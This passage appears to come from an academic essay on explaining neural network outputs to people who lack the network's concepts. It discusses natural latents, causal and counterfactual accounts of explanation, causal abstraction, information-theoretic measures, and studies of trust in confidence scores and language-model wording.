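*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical answer to a question that Jha and colleagues' results leave open, which is when translation is guaranteed to be possible. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that observe the same things but explain them with their own hidden variables, called latents, which play the role of concepts. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the second agent's, whatever latent the second agent uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of the second agent's latent can work out the value of the first's.

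For observations in two parts, X₁ and X₂, the first agent's latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation.** As with the scenes of Parameshwara and colleagues, once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to work out Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the details of a distant chunk.

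In a smaller example, a dealer takes two packs of playing cards, either both all red or both all black, and deals one card from each. The first agent's latent is the colour. Either card reveals it, and once the colour is known, the first card doesn't help in guessing the second. The second agent has no concept of colour and thinks about which factory made the packs. Factories 1 to 3 make red packs and factories 4 to 6 make black ones. The second agent's concept still determines the colour, because "factory 2" implies red. The colour need not determine the factory, and here it doesn't, because red packs could come from any of factories 1 to 3.

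Now suppose the first agent's latent is the colour plus the first card's suit. This latent still satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because the second card doesn't reveal the first card's suit. The second agent can't work out the suit from the factory.

The theorem holds because the second agent's latent must also satisfy mediation, so it accounts for everything the two cards have in common. Both cards reveal the colour, so the latent must contain the colour in some form. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second agent could use either card as its latent, so a concept that can be worked out from every permitted latent must be one that each card reveals on its own.

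The result also survives small errors. If the conditions nearly hold, the second agent's latent leaves only a little uncertainty about the first's.

This requires less of the second agent than the theorem of Parameshwara and colleagues, which required both agents to strip their representations down perfectly. But it still depends on three assumptions. The agents must make the same predictions about the observations, divide them into the same parts, and each have a latent that accounts for everything those parts have in common. The first assumption excludes many of the most interesting cases. AlphaZero and a grandmaster, for example, would often predict different continuations of the same game. The second is easier to meet, but it is still a small agreement, like the one Achille and Soatto's pixel locations provide.

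The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, as the mushroom texture illustrates. Suppose every patch of a cap shows the texture. If a forager's concepts accounted for everything that two patches of the same cap have in common, they would determine whether the cap has the texture, even if she had no word for it. But if she has never noticed the texture, the patches share something her concepts don't account for, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

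Even when the theorem applies, the agents have to find the translation, perhaps with a method like vec2vec, or by trial and error as in Juba and Sudan's theorems. And not every set of observations has a natural latent.

Where there is one, though, a new word for it should be fairly easy to learn. If the first agent sends "red", the second may need only a few labelled deals to learn that it means factories 1 to 3. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about babies, who learn new words from a handful of examples and so must already have ruled out most possible meanings.

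## Causal accounts of explanation and their dependence on vocabulary

A translation between two mushroom networks could carry over the texture, but not the fact that the texture led to "poisonous". Causal accounts of explanation are about facts of that kind. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that to explain an event is to say what it depended on, and that an event depended on something if intervening on that thing would have changed the event. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt a view of this kind in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). As they summarize it, an explanation identifies what made the difference, answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and gives us some control over the outcome, at least in principle.

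### Which change flips the output

A structural causal model has two kinds of variable. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous ones, and equations inside the model determine the endogenous ones. A very simple model of the mushroom network might have two features, G for the gills and T for the nameless texture. G is 0 if the gills are brown and 1 if they are white. T is 0 if the cap lacks the texture, 1 if the texture is faint and 2 if it is strong. Whatever happened in the woods before the forager took her photograph is exogenous. Suppose the network's output follows this equation:

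output = "poisonous" if G + T ≥ 2, otherwise "edible"

| | No texture (0) | Faint texture (1) | Strong texture (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brown gills (0)** | edible | edible | poisonous |
| **White gills (1)** | edible | poisonous | poisonous |

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The usual notation for forcing T to be 0 is do(T = 0). Observing that T is 0 is different from forcing it to be 0, because caps without the texture may also tend to have brown gills.

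The forager's mushroom has white gills and a strong texture, so the sum is 3. We can now work out what each change would do:

- do(G = 0) makes the sum 2, and the output is still "poisonous".
- do(T = 1) also makes the sum 2, and the output is still "poisonous".
- do(T = 0) makes the sum 1, and the output becomes "edible".
- do(G = 0, T = 1) makes the sum 1, and the output becomes "edible".

Removing the texture completely is the only change to a single feature that flips the output. The gills decide the output whenever a mushroom's texture is faint, but changing them alone would have made no difference for this mushroom.

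### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Woodward's account, as summarised so far, doesn't mention an explainee. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl include one in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), where an explanation is roughly something that the explainee doesn't know for certain but that would, if true, be a cause of the explanandum.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause includes some events without which the outcome would still have happened. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Removing one match would not have saved the forest, but it seems wrong to conclude that neither match was a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow us, within limits, to set other variables to different values when we test for a cause. If the second match had not fallen, the first would have made the difference, so the first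 match counts as a cause.

By the same reasoning, the white gills count as a cause of the output "poisonous", because they would have made the difference if the texture had been faint. Halpern's 2015 revision requires the other variables to keep their actual values during the test, so under that definition the gills are not a cause. Both definitions are applied to the same equation, so people can agree completely about how a network works and still disagree about what caused its output.

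The definition of explanation also needs a way to represent what the explainee knows. Halpern and Pearl use the set K of all contexts she considers possible, where a context is one setting of the exogenous variables. A fact X = x then explains an event relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- **EX1.** The event happens in every context in K. The explainee already accepts that it happened and wants to know why.
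- **EX2.** In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the event, meaning a cause that may include irrelevant extras.
- **EX3.** X = x is minimal, so no part of it would meet EX2 alone. This removes the extras.
- **EX4.** X = x is false in at least one context in K and true in at least one other. It has to be news to the explainee, but not something she has ruled out.

Suppose the forager knows the network's equation and can see that the gills are white, but can't tell how strong the texture is. Given the output, the texture must be either faint or strong. "The texture is strong" meets all four conditions, while "the gills are white" fails EX4 because she already knows it. But a friend who has only heard the output by phone must also consider brown gills with a strong texture, so for him "the gills are white" is an explanation.

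Halpern and Pearl take a similar example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. For someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but not that Johansson worked with it, his job explains the illness. Someone who knows about his job but not about the danger of asbestos needs to hear about the danger instead.

To cover such cases, they give a more general definition in which the explainee can also be uncertain about the causal model. An explanation then has two parts: some causal information, such as "prayers do not cause fires", and a fact. But EX4 still requires that the explainee not already know the fact. Read literally, this excludes someone who knows about Johansson's job and lacks only the causal information, which is one of the cases they set out to cover. It would also exclude a forager who can see the texture but doesn't know that the network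 responds to it. Halpern's later version, which *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses, avoids this by treating novelty as an extra condition that makes an explanation nontrivial.

After these revisions, what counts as an explanation still depends on knowledge. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) considers two people who throw rocks at a bottle. Relative to one state of knowledge, the explanation of why the bottle shattered has to mention both throws, while relative to another, either throw is an explanation by itself.

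Explanations in this framework can also be partial. Suppose Victoria has a tan and has just been to the Canary Islands. Her holiday doesn't fully explain the tan, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have used a tanning salon. If the explainee thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny there, the holiday is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. A falling barometer does not explain rain at all in this framework, because forcing the needle up would not stop the rain.

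### Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions

People affected by an automated decision often want to know what would have changed it. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving them counterfactual explanations. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. To produce such a statement, a program searches for the smallest change to the input that leads to a different output. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its system works.

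Finding the "smallest" change requires a way to compare different kinds of change. The network would have classified the forager's mushroom as "edible" if the texture had been two steps weaker, or if it had been one step weaker and the gills had been brown. Both changes take two steps, so which is smaller depends on whether a step in texture counts for more than a step in gill colour, and the network's equation doesn't specify this.

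The loan example is easy to follow partly because the program's inputs already have names like "income". The inputs to an image network are pixels, and the smallest change that flips its output may be a faint pattern of noise spread across the photograph. The forager could truthfully be told that the output would have been "edible" if these 3,000 pixels had been slightly darker, but could do nothing with this information.

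*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends Halpern and Pearl's definition to questions of the form "why this rather than that?". The forager could ask why the network output "poisonous" rather than "edible", or why it output "poisonous" for this mushroom but not for the one beside it. If both mushrooms have white gills, the answer to the second question has to be about the texture.

### Whether causal accounts explain the wrong thing

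Achille and Soatto discuss causal accounts in two sentences. They understand causality as the study of how an inference would have changed if someone had acted differently. In their view, knowing this provides information about the model, not about the concept or the outcome of the inference.

Interventions on a model may reveal nothing about the world. For example, an explainer could edit the photograph repeatedly and learn nothing about the toxin.

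But the model is often what people want to understand. The rejected applicant wants to know why the bank's system refused her. A developer whose network classifies a harmless mushroom as poisonous can't find the reason in the mushroom's chemistry, because the network made the mistake. It also seems wrong that causal analysis leaves out the outcome. Removing the texture is the only change to a single feature that would have changed the output, and this is a fact about why the network produced that output for that photograph. Achille and Soatto may mean that causal analysis doesn't show whether the output was correct. That is true, but an explanation of why somebody believes something doesn't usually show that the belief is correct either.

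Causal explanations don't have to be about models. Johansson's job, for example, explains his illness. Elsewhere in the same paper, Achille and Soatto rely on interventions to learn about concepts. They count controlling a camera as an intervention, and argue that a learner who can move the camera to see behind an obstacle can eventually tell apart physical objects that a passive observer might confuse forever. So their complaint applies to interventions on a model, not to causal accounts in general.

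A more limited version of the complaint holds. Editing T shows that T made a difference, but not what T is. To understand what T is, the explainee needs to connect the variable to something she can recognise, which is again the problem of concept alignment.

### The choice of variables

Causal facts do not depend on an audience, which is a central point of the ontic view. But stating a causal fact requires choosing variables, and that choice affects which causal claims are true.

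What counts as a cause can depend on how the explanandum is described. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that had heavy rain in April and electrical storms in May and June. Lightning started a fire in June, but without the rain, the forest would have been dry enough to burn in May. On their definition, the April rain is a cause of the fire happening in June, but not of there being a fire. Someone who asks "why was there a fire?" should therefore get a different answer from someone who asks "why was there a fire in June?"

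Another difficulty is that some variables combine things with different effects. Woodward discusses this in his work on variable choice, using an example from the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, two of which have opposite associations with heart disease. Raising someone's total cholesterol by ten points therefore has no definite effect on her heart, because the effect depends on which kind goes up. One of Woodward's criteria for choosing variables is that their effects shouldn't depend on how one changes them.

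"Rough" has the same defect in the forager's case. The explainer might tell her that the output would have been "edible" if the cap had not been rough. That claim is true for some ways of smoothing the cap and false for others, so "rough" fails as a causal variable whoever the audience is.

T is a better variable than "rough" by Woodward's criteria, but those criteria don't supply a name for T that the forager knows. A variable that is ideal for describing how the network works may therefore be useless for describing it to her.

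Halpern and Pearl's definition also depends on vocabulary because it assumes that the explainee has the model's variables. The definition is relative to the explainee, who can be ignorant of a variable's value and, in the general version, of the equations. But every context she considers is a setting of those variables. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* gives the example of "intraepithelial", a term that may be essential in an explanation to a doctor and gibberish to a patient. The patient isn't wondering whether her growth is intraepithelial, and a set of contexts can't represent the absence of that question.

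Halpern and Pearl come close to this point with the example of a television that has sound but no picture. Its owner knows of only one cause, a faulty picture tube, but she also knows that the picture sometimes fails when the tube is fine. In the model, an exogenous variable accounts for these other failures, and explanations can't mention exogenous variables, so the missing picture has no full explanation. If we add an endogenous variable that copies the exogenous one, it has an explanation. They call this adding "names" to create explanations and say it is common, as when people introduced gods to explain otherwise mysterious events or doctors named clusters of symptoms.

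The mushroom texture fits this pattern. Suppose the forager's model has a variable for the gills but treats everything else about the cap as background. She already knows the gills are white, so that can't explain the output to her, and her model has no other variable that could. Once the model includes T, "T is strong" becomes an explanation.

As the comparison with gods shows, adding a name satisfies the formal definition even if the name means only "whatever caused this". T is better because somebody can intervene on it separately, by editing the photograph, and can check for it in other photographs before seeing the output. A name for a cluster of symptoms becomes a real explanation in much the same way, when doctors find an underlying cause they can detect and treat.

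### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

A trained network is a causal model, with one variable for every number it computes. Nobody can follow an explanation with millions of variables, so researchers look for a simpler model that behaves the same way under interventions. The relation between the two models is called causal abstraction.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling and a frowning face. It is "no" for two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face.

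One obvious algorithm has three steps. It checks whether the first pair matches and calls the answer B₁, checks the second pair and calls the answer B₂, and then outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that does this. It represents each picture by a number, and two of its units compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ and x₂ are the same, both units are 0. Otherwise exactly one of the units is positive. So B₁ corresponds to whether these two units are equal, and another two units correspond to B₂ in the same way.

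For the algorithm to be an abstraction of the network, it has to match under interventions as well as in normal use. If L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions, then for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

Researchers test this by swapping values between inputs. For example, they might run the network on two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face, for which the answer is "no". They then set the units for B₁ to the values they have when the first pair is a diamond and a square. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the output should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

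Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the one built by hand, because they spread information over many overlapping units. In earlier work on a network trained for this puzzle, Geiger and others could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate sets of units. But the algorithm fit the network when they rotated the coordinates of a layer, making each new variable a weighted sum of the old ones.

Rotation is one of many ways to describe the same system with different variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that solves the puzzle. It computes B₁, computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, and has no part that stands for B₂. But B₁ and the final answer together determine B₂, so a suitable translation makes this circuit match the three-step algorithm too. Under this translation, some simple interventions on the algorithm, such as setting B₁ to a fixed value, correspond to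 rewriting several of the circuit's rules at once. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we should still call this the same algorithm.

A match can also be imperfect. Suppose a network behaves exactly like the algorithm except for one pair of different pictures, which it treats as the same. We could say that the network represents sameness and gets this pair wrong. Or we could replace B₂ with a slightly different variable that builds in the exception, which would make the match perfect. The second description is more causally accurate, but most people would find the first more useful because it is simpler and uses a concept they already have. The first also lets us call the output a mistake.

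### When the matching has no limits

How complicated can a translation be before the match means nothing? In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the answer is that without some restriction, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. They prove this under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different numbers in every layer.
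- In every layer, some setting of the numbers leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

They allow a map that transforms the numbers in each layer in any reversible way. Roughly, because each layer still contains all the information about the input, a complicated enough map can calculate the values of the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network never computed them. When researchers swap one of these values, the reverse map can convert the result into numbers that make the network give the required output. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm, while the network only has to store the input and produce an answer.

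A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. For the puzzle about pairs, they used a small three-layer network that was over 99% accurate. With rotations and similar linear maps, the three-step algorithm fitted much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest where the network makes the comparison. With a more flexible, non-linear map, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The flexible map even reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. But an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map still being too small.

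They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the flexible map fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to succeed only after about 3,000 steps of training, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage.

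A model with random weights can't complete these sentences at all, so it can't be completing them by tracking the order of the names. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a high score means little if the map is flexible enough. They also undermine the hope that intervening on a network, unlike merely looking for correlations inside it, guarantees that an explanation describes what the network does.

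One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as expected if the map were detecting something the model had learned. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may add something that isn't in the model. A linear map would also miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction.

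Sutter and colleagues call the choice between strict and loose maps a dilemma, because researchers can miss what is there if the map is too strict and find things that aren't there if it is too loose. They recommend deciding case by case. Geiger and colleagues make the choice part of their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations. They think which translations are suitable should depend on what we want from an explanation, and that questions of generalisation and prediction are the best guide.

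A further experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the emphasis on generalisation. They trained the flexible map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, and its accuracy was low. A map that has found something the model uses should still work with new names, so this test helps detect maps that have merely memorised their examples. But the maps in the main experiments also worked on unseen sentences when the names were familiar, so the test cases have to differ from the training examples in the right way. Deciding which differences are relevant takes some prior idea of what the variable is supposed to mean.

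The main danger for explanation is a translation that is too flexible. An explainer who wants to use only the forager's words could write a rule about gills, rings and smells that happens to give the same outputs as the network, then train a map until the network appeared to follow the rule. Every intervention might then come out as the rule predicts, even though the network was still responding to the texture. The risk is greatest when the explainer chooses the vocabulary first and lets the map be as complicated as necessary.

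### What a word adds to a true causal claim

A causal account does suggest a way to convey a cause that has no name. The explainer could show the forager her own photograph, marked "poisonous", beside a copy marked "edible" that lacks only the texture. Unlike an outline drawn around the cap, the two photographs rule out its colour and shape as the reason, since both are unchanged. They also show that the texture made a difference, which the lesson with the forty caps could not.

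She can understand this without having a word for the texture, but she must know what the two outputs mean and trust that nothing else has changed. The explainer must also be able to remove the texture without changing anything else, which may take a lot of work inside the network. Still, these requirements are much weaker than requiring a shared symbol for every part of the explanation.

The pair of photographs conveys one causal fact about one mushroom. To convey the whole equation, the explainer would need six photographs, one for each combination in the table. Ten features, each present or absent, would give 1,024 combinations. If the forager had a word for the texture, one sentence would cover all six cases: a strong texture is always enough for "poisonous", and a faint one is enough only if the gills are white.

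A word for the texture would also let the forager use the claim when the explainer isn't there. She could ask what the network would do with a cap she has only heard about, tell another forager what to look for, or notice that the network doesn't use the mushroom's smell, which she considers important. A developer may be able to do some of this with an arbitrary label such as "T", but only with access to a slider that controls the variable. The forager has to recognise the texture in the woods, so a label would help her only if it came with enough examples. If she only wants to know why the network rejected the mushroom in her basket, the two photographs may be enough.

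## Uncertainty-based accounts of explanation and their dependence on vocabulary

The forager might ask why the network output "poisonous" because the output surprised her or because she doubts it. If she has eaten this kind of mushroom for years but knows the network is almost never wrong, she may accept the output and still be puzzled by it. If she expected "poisonous" but has heard that the network is unreliable, the output doesn't puzzle her, and she only wants to know whether to rely on it. People call both of these uncertainty, but an explanation that removes one may not remove the other.

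### Making an event less surprising

Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, held that an explanation has to raise the "belief value" of the explanandum relative to what a particular person knows. The difficulty is that somebody who asks why an event happened already believes that it happened, so nothing can raise her belief any further. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, describe how he dealt with this in a 1988 book. We imagine that she gives up her belief in the event but keeps as many of her other beliefs as possible, a step called contraction. If Pr⁻ stands for her probabilities after this step, X explains an event E to her when

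Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E)

and she doesn't already know X.

In Chajewska and Halpern's example, David has the flu, and the explanation is that he was playing with Sara, who also has it. Suppose a friend would have given David a 5% chance of catching the flu, but a 40% chance if she had known this. Learning it then gives her what Gärdenfors calls "cognitive relief".

Gärdenfors measured an explanation's power by subtracting the old probability from the new one, but Chajewska and Halpern prefer to divide the new one by the old. They compare an explanation that raises a probability from 0.500001 to 0.51 with one that raises it from 0.000001 to 0.01. The difference is about 0.01 in both cases, but the ratio is 1.02 in the first and 10,000 in the second. The ratio better fits our sense that the second explanation achieves much more. It also converts easily to bits. The surprise of an event with probability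 p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another. The friend's probability rose eightfold, so the explanation removed 3 bits of surprise.

The definition counts some very bad explanations as good ones. "David has the flu and this coin landed heads" raises the probability that David has the flu to 1, so it counts as the best possible explanation for anyone who doesn't know how the coin landed. The definition can also treat an effect as an explanation of its cause. If a doctor tells Bob that David has a certain disease, learning that David has one of its symptoms makes the disease less surprising, but the symptom isn't why he has the disease. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, repeat Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills. Given suitable background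 beliefs, hearing about the pills might make it less surprising that he hasn't become pregnant, but the pills made no difference.

Gärdenfors knew about such cases and would have called the symptom a non-causal explanation of the disease. Chajewska and Halpern reply that nobody would accept it as an explanation at all. They add that the symptom would be a good answer if Bob had asked why the doctor *believed* David had the disease, since seeing the symptom caused the belief. Likewise, the texture explains the network's output but not the mushroom's toxicity.

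Vocabulary enters this account through X. One way to exclude the coin is to allow only certain kinds of statement, such as names of diseases, but Chajewska and Halpern point out that the restriction then needs a justification. More basically, Pr⁻(E | X) exists only if the explainee's probabilities cover X. In a simple version of the theory, X combines statements from a finite list, and the explainee has a probability for every combination. Gärdenfors also allows statistics, such as "70% of those who work with asbestos develop lung cancer". But a forager who has never thought about the texture has no probability for "the texture is strong", so it can't count as an explanation for her under this definition. Halpern and Pearl's definition, which builds on Gärdenfors's, has the same limit.

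Chajewska and Halpern assume for simplicity that the user knows exactly what the system knows, though they admit this is unrealistic. On that assumption, the question of whether the user would understand the explanation can't arise.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

In machine learning, Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, treat explaining as reducing the surprise of a prediction. They score an explanation e of a prediction ŷ, for a user whose understanding of the case is u, by

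I(e; ŷ | u) = E[ log₂ ( p(ŷ, e | u) / ( p(ŷ | u) · p(e | u) ) ) ]

This is the mutual information between the explanation e and the prediction ŷ, given what the user knows, u. It equals the average number of bits by which e reduces uncertainty about ŷ for someone who already has u.

For example, the output of the simple mushroom network depends on gill colour and texture strength. If all six combinations are equally common, somebody who knows neither feature faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the output, because three of the six lead to "poisonous". Somebody who knows only the gill colour faces about 0.92 bits, because for each colour, two of the three texture strengths lead to one output and the third leads to the other.

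| What the explanation reveals | To someone who knows neither feature | To someone who can see the gills |
|---|---|---|
| The gills | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
| The texture | 0.67 bits | 0.92 bits |

The texture is more informative to the person who can see the gills because the two features together determine the output. *Learning to Explain* (2018) uses the measure without u, as in the first column of figures, which does not account for what a particular user already knows. Jung and Nardelli add u so that explanations can differ from person to person.

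They then search for the explanation with the highest score. In the case they work out in detail, an explanation is a short list of the input's features. The user supplies her own summary u for a sample of cases, and the algorithm looks for the few features that, together with u, best predict the output. In their example, a program predicts the brightness of one pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from the pixels near it, and u is the average brightness of those nearby pixels.

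So u represents what the user understands about the case, not whether she can understand e. A forager who can see the gills but has no concept of the texture has the same u as an expert who knows the texture well, so "The texture is faint" would score the same for both. Jung and Nardelli acknowledge that people differ in this way, noting that a simple linear model may be clear to one user and a black box to another who has never studied linear algebra. Their method deals with comprehensibility by searching only a limited set of possible explanations. Somebody has to choose that set with the user's vocabulary in mind before the formula is useful to her.

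*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses a related measure, the uncertainty about the prediction that remains once we know u, and trains the model itself to keep it low. Such a model's predictions would rarely surprise the user, so she would seldom need an explanation. But if the training gave this aim too much weight, the model would learn to give the predictions she expected even when she was wrong. If she had misjudged a mushroom, she would need a prediction that surprised her.

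### A listener who has the code reversed

A small example shows why a measure of this kind isn't enough. Suppose the network's verdict is equally likely to be "poisonous" or "edible", so its surprise is 1 bit. A lamp always glows red when the verdict is "poisonous" and blue when it is "edible". The forager and a friend can see the lamp but not the verdict. The forager knows the code but allows for some error, so she assigns a probability of 90% to the verdict the lamp indicates. Her friend has the code reversed, so he assigns 90% to the wrong verdict and 10% to the right one.

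| | Probability given to the right verdict | Remaining surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lamp comes on | 50% | 1 bit |
| The forager | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| Her friend | 10% | 3.32 bits |

The friend would have been better off not seeing the lamp. But the mutual information between the lamp and the verdict is 1 bit in both cases, because it depends only on how the colours are paired with the verdicts, not on what anyone thinks the colours mean.

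In general, the surprise that a listener has left, averaged over many signals, is

H(ŷ | e) + D

where H(ŷ | e) is the uncertainty that the signal leaves for someone who interprets it perfectly, and D is the average penalty for interpreting it differently (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the listener's). Here H(ŷ | e) is 0, and D is 0.15 bits for the forager and 3.32 for her friend. Mutual information describes a listener for whom D is 0. It therefore presupposes a decoder, which is the thing that an advocate of shared vocabularies says the two parties need. In *Learning to Explain*, maximising mutual information amounts to finding the features that allow the shortest coded message about the model's output. But the code relies on the model's own probabilities for each output given those features, which a human listener doesn't have.

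Letting e be the friend's interpretation of the lamp instead of its colour doesn't repair the measure. He thinks "edible" whenever the verdict is "poisonous" and vice versa, so his interpretation still determines the verdict and the mutual information is still 1 bit. To find his mistake, we have to compare the probabilities he gives with the actual verdicts. Gärdenfors's definition does use the explainee's own probabilities, but it takes X to be a statement she already understands, so it doesn't cover how she gets from a signal to X.

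Mutual information still matters to the friend because it puts an upper limit on what he could learn from the lamp. If he saw a few verdicts alongside the lamp, he would realise his mistake and could then use the full bit, whereas feedback would not help him with a lamp that changed colour at random. He has only one other code to try when there are two colours, but ten colours and ten verdicts can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, so someone who already knew the code would save him a lot of work.

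### When people ask because they have doubts

Achille and Soatto mention uncertainty for a different reason. They attribute part of explainable AI to people wanting an explanation "because we do not trust the inference". They don't pursue the point because that would require a definition of uncertainty. If distrust were the only reason for asking, a reliable estimate of how likely the output is to be correct might be a better answer than an explanation.

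*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared the two. Participants recruited online used eight attributes, such as age and occupation, to guess whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess they could keep their own answer or use a program's, and they earned a small bonus for being right. The program was right in 75% of the cases and the participants in 65%.

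In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw a confidence score with each case, worded as how many times out of 10 the program was correct "on individuals similar to this one". They used the program's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. This held even for those who had to decide whether to hand the case to the program before seeing its answer. Participants without scores relied on the program about equally at every level of confidence, although they learned after every case whether the program had been right.

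In the second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had pushed the program towards its answer. They relied on the program about as much when it was unsure as when it was confident, even though a chart in which no attribute stands out might be expected to make people cautious. People who saw neither a chart nor a score did the same.

Neither the scores nor the charts made the final answers significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the same cases tended to be difficult for both the program and the participants. When a score gave someone reason not to rely on the program, her own guess was no better. Some participants knew that they could see an attribute that wasn't available to the program, but this didn't help much either, perhaps because the program was almost as accurate without it.

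The finding about scores is fairly solid for this task, but the finding about explanations is weak. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, the study tested only one kind of chart, and the participants were not experts. Chajewska and Halpern cite a 1992 study in which medical students trusted a diagnostic program more when it explained its diagnosis, but were also more confident in disagreeing with it when the explanation did not account for the whole case. The students already knew the vocabulary of the explanations and enough medicine to notice a gap. A person guessing incomes from a bar chart also knows what "age" and "occupation" mean, but may have little idea how much each should matter.

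### What readers take from a language model's wording

Language models usually answer in sentences, without a confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can tell from those sentences whether an answer is right in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its internal probabilities. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

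Participants were much worse than the models' own internal figures at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' confidence was higher for it only about 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

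In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the wording and the length of the explanations. Participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those worded as "sure". Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

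The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with numerical scores, although the tasks differ too much for this study to count as a replication.

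The method is limited because nobody took part in a session where the wording matched the model's confidence throughout. People who had used such a system for a while might rely on its phrases more, or interpret them more accurately. The models are also old, and the gap may be larger or smaller for newer ones.

The gap in the first experiment arose because the ordinary explanations didn't convey the models' uncertainty well, not because anyone lacked the vocabulary. Everyone involved knew what "not sure" means, and participants responded sensibly to the phrase when they saw it. So two parties can share all the words they need and still fail to communicate because the explainer doesn't use them.

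### Numbers, bets and track records

A confidence score needs fewer shared words than a reason does. To use "poisonous, 9 times out of 10", the forager has to understand only the verdict and the frequency, whatever the network has detected about the mushroom. If two caps look alike to her but differ in the nameless texture, the network may give one a 9 and the other a 6. She then benefits from the network's use of a concept that she doesn't have and that nobody could name for her.

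The few words that remain still have to mean the same thing to her as to the network's developers. If they counted every mushroom that causes a stomach ache as poisonous, and she thinks the word means deadly, even an accurate score will mislead her. She can also read the score backwards, because "Edible, 10%" could mean either that the network has little confidence in its verdict or that there is a 10% chance of poisoning. Zhang and colleagues worded their scores as frequencies partly because earlier research had found these easier to understand than probabilities, and they warn that some people may still not find a number meaningful.

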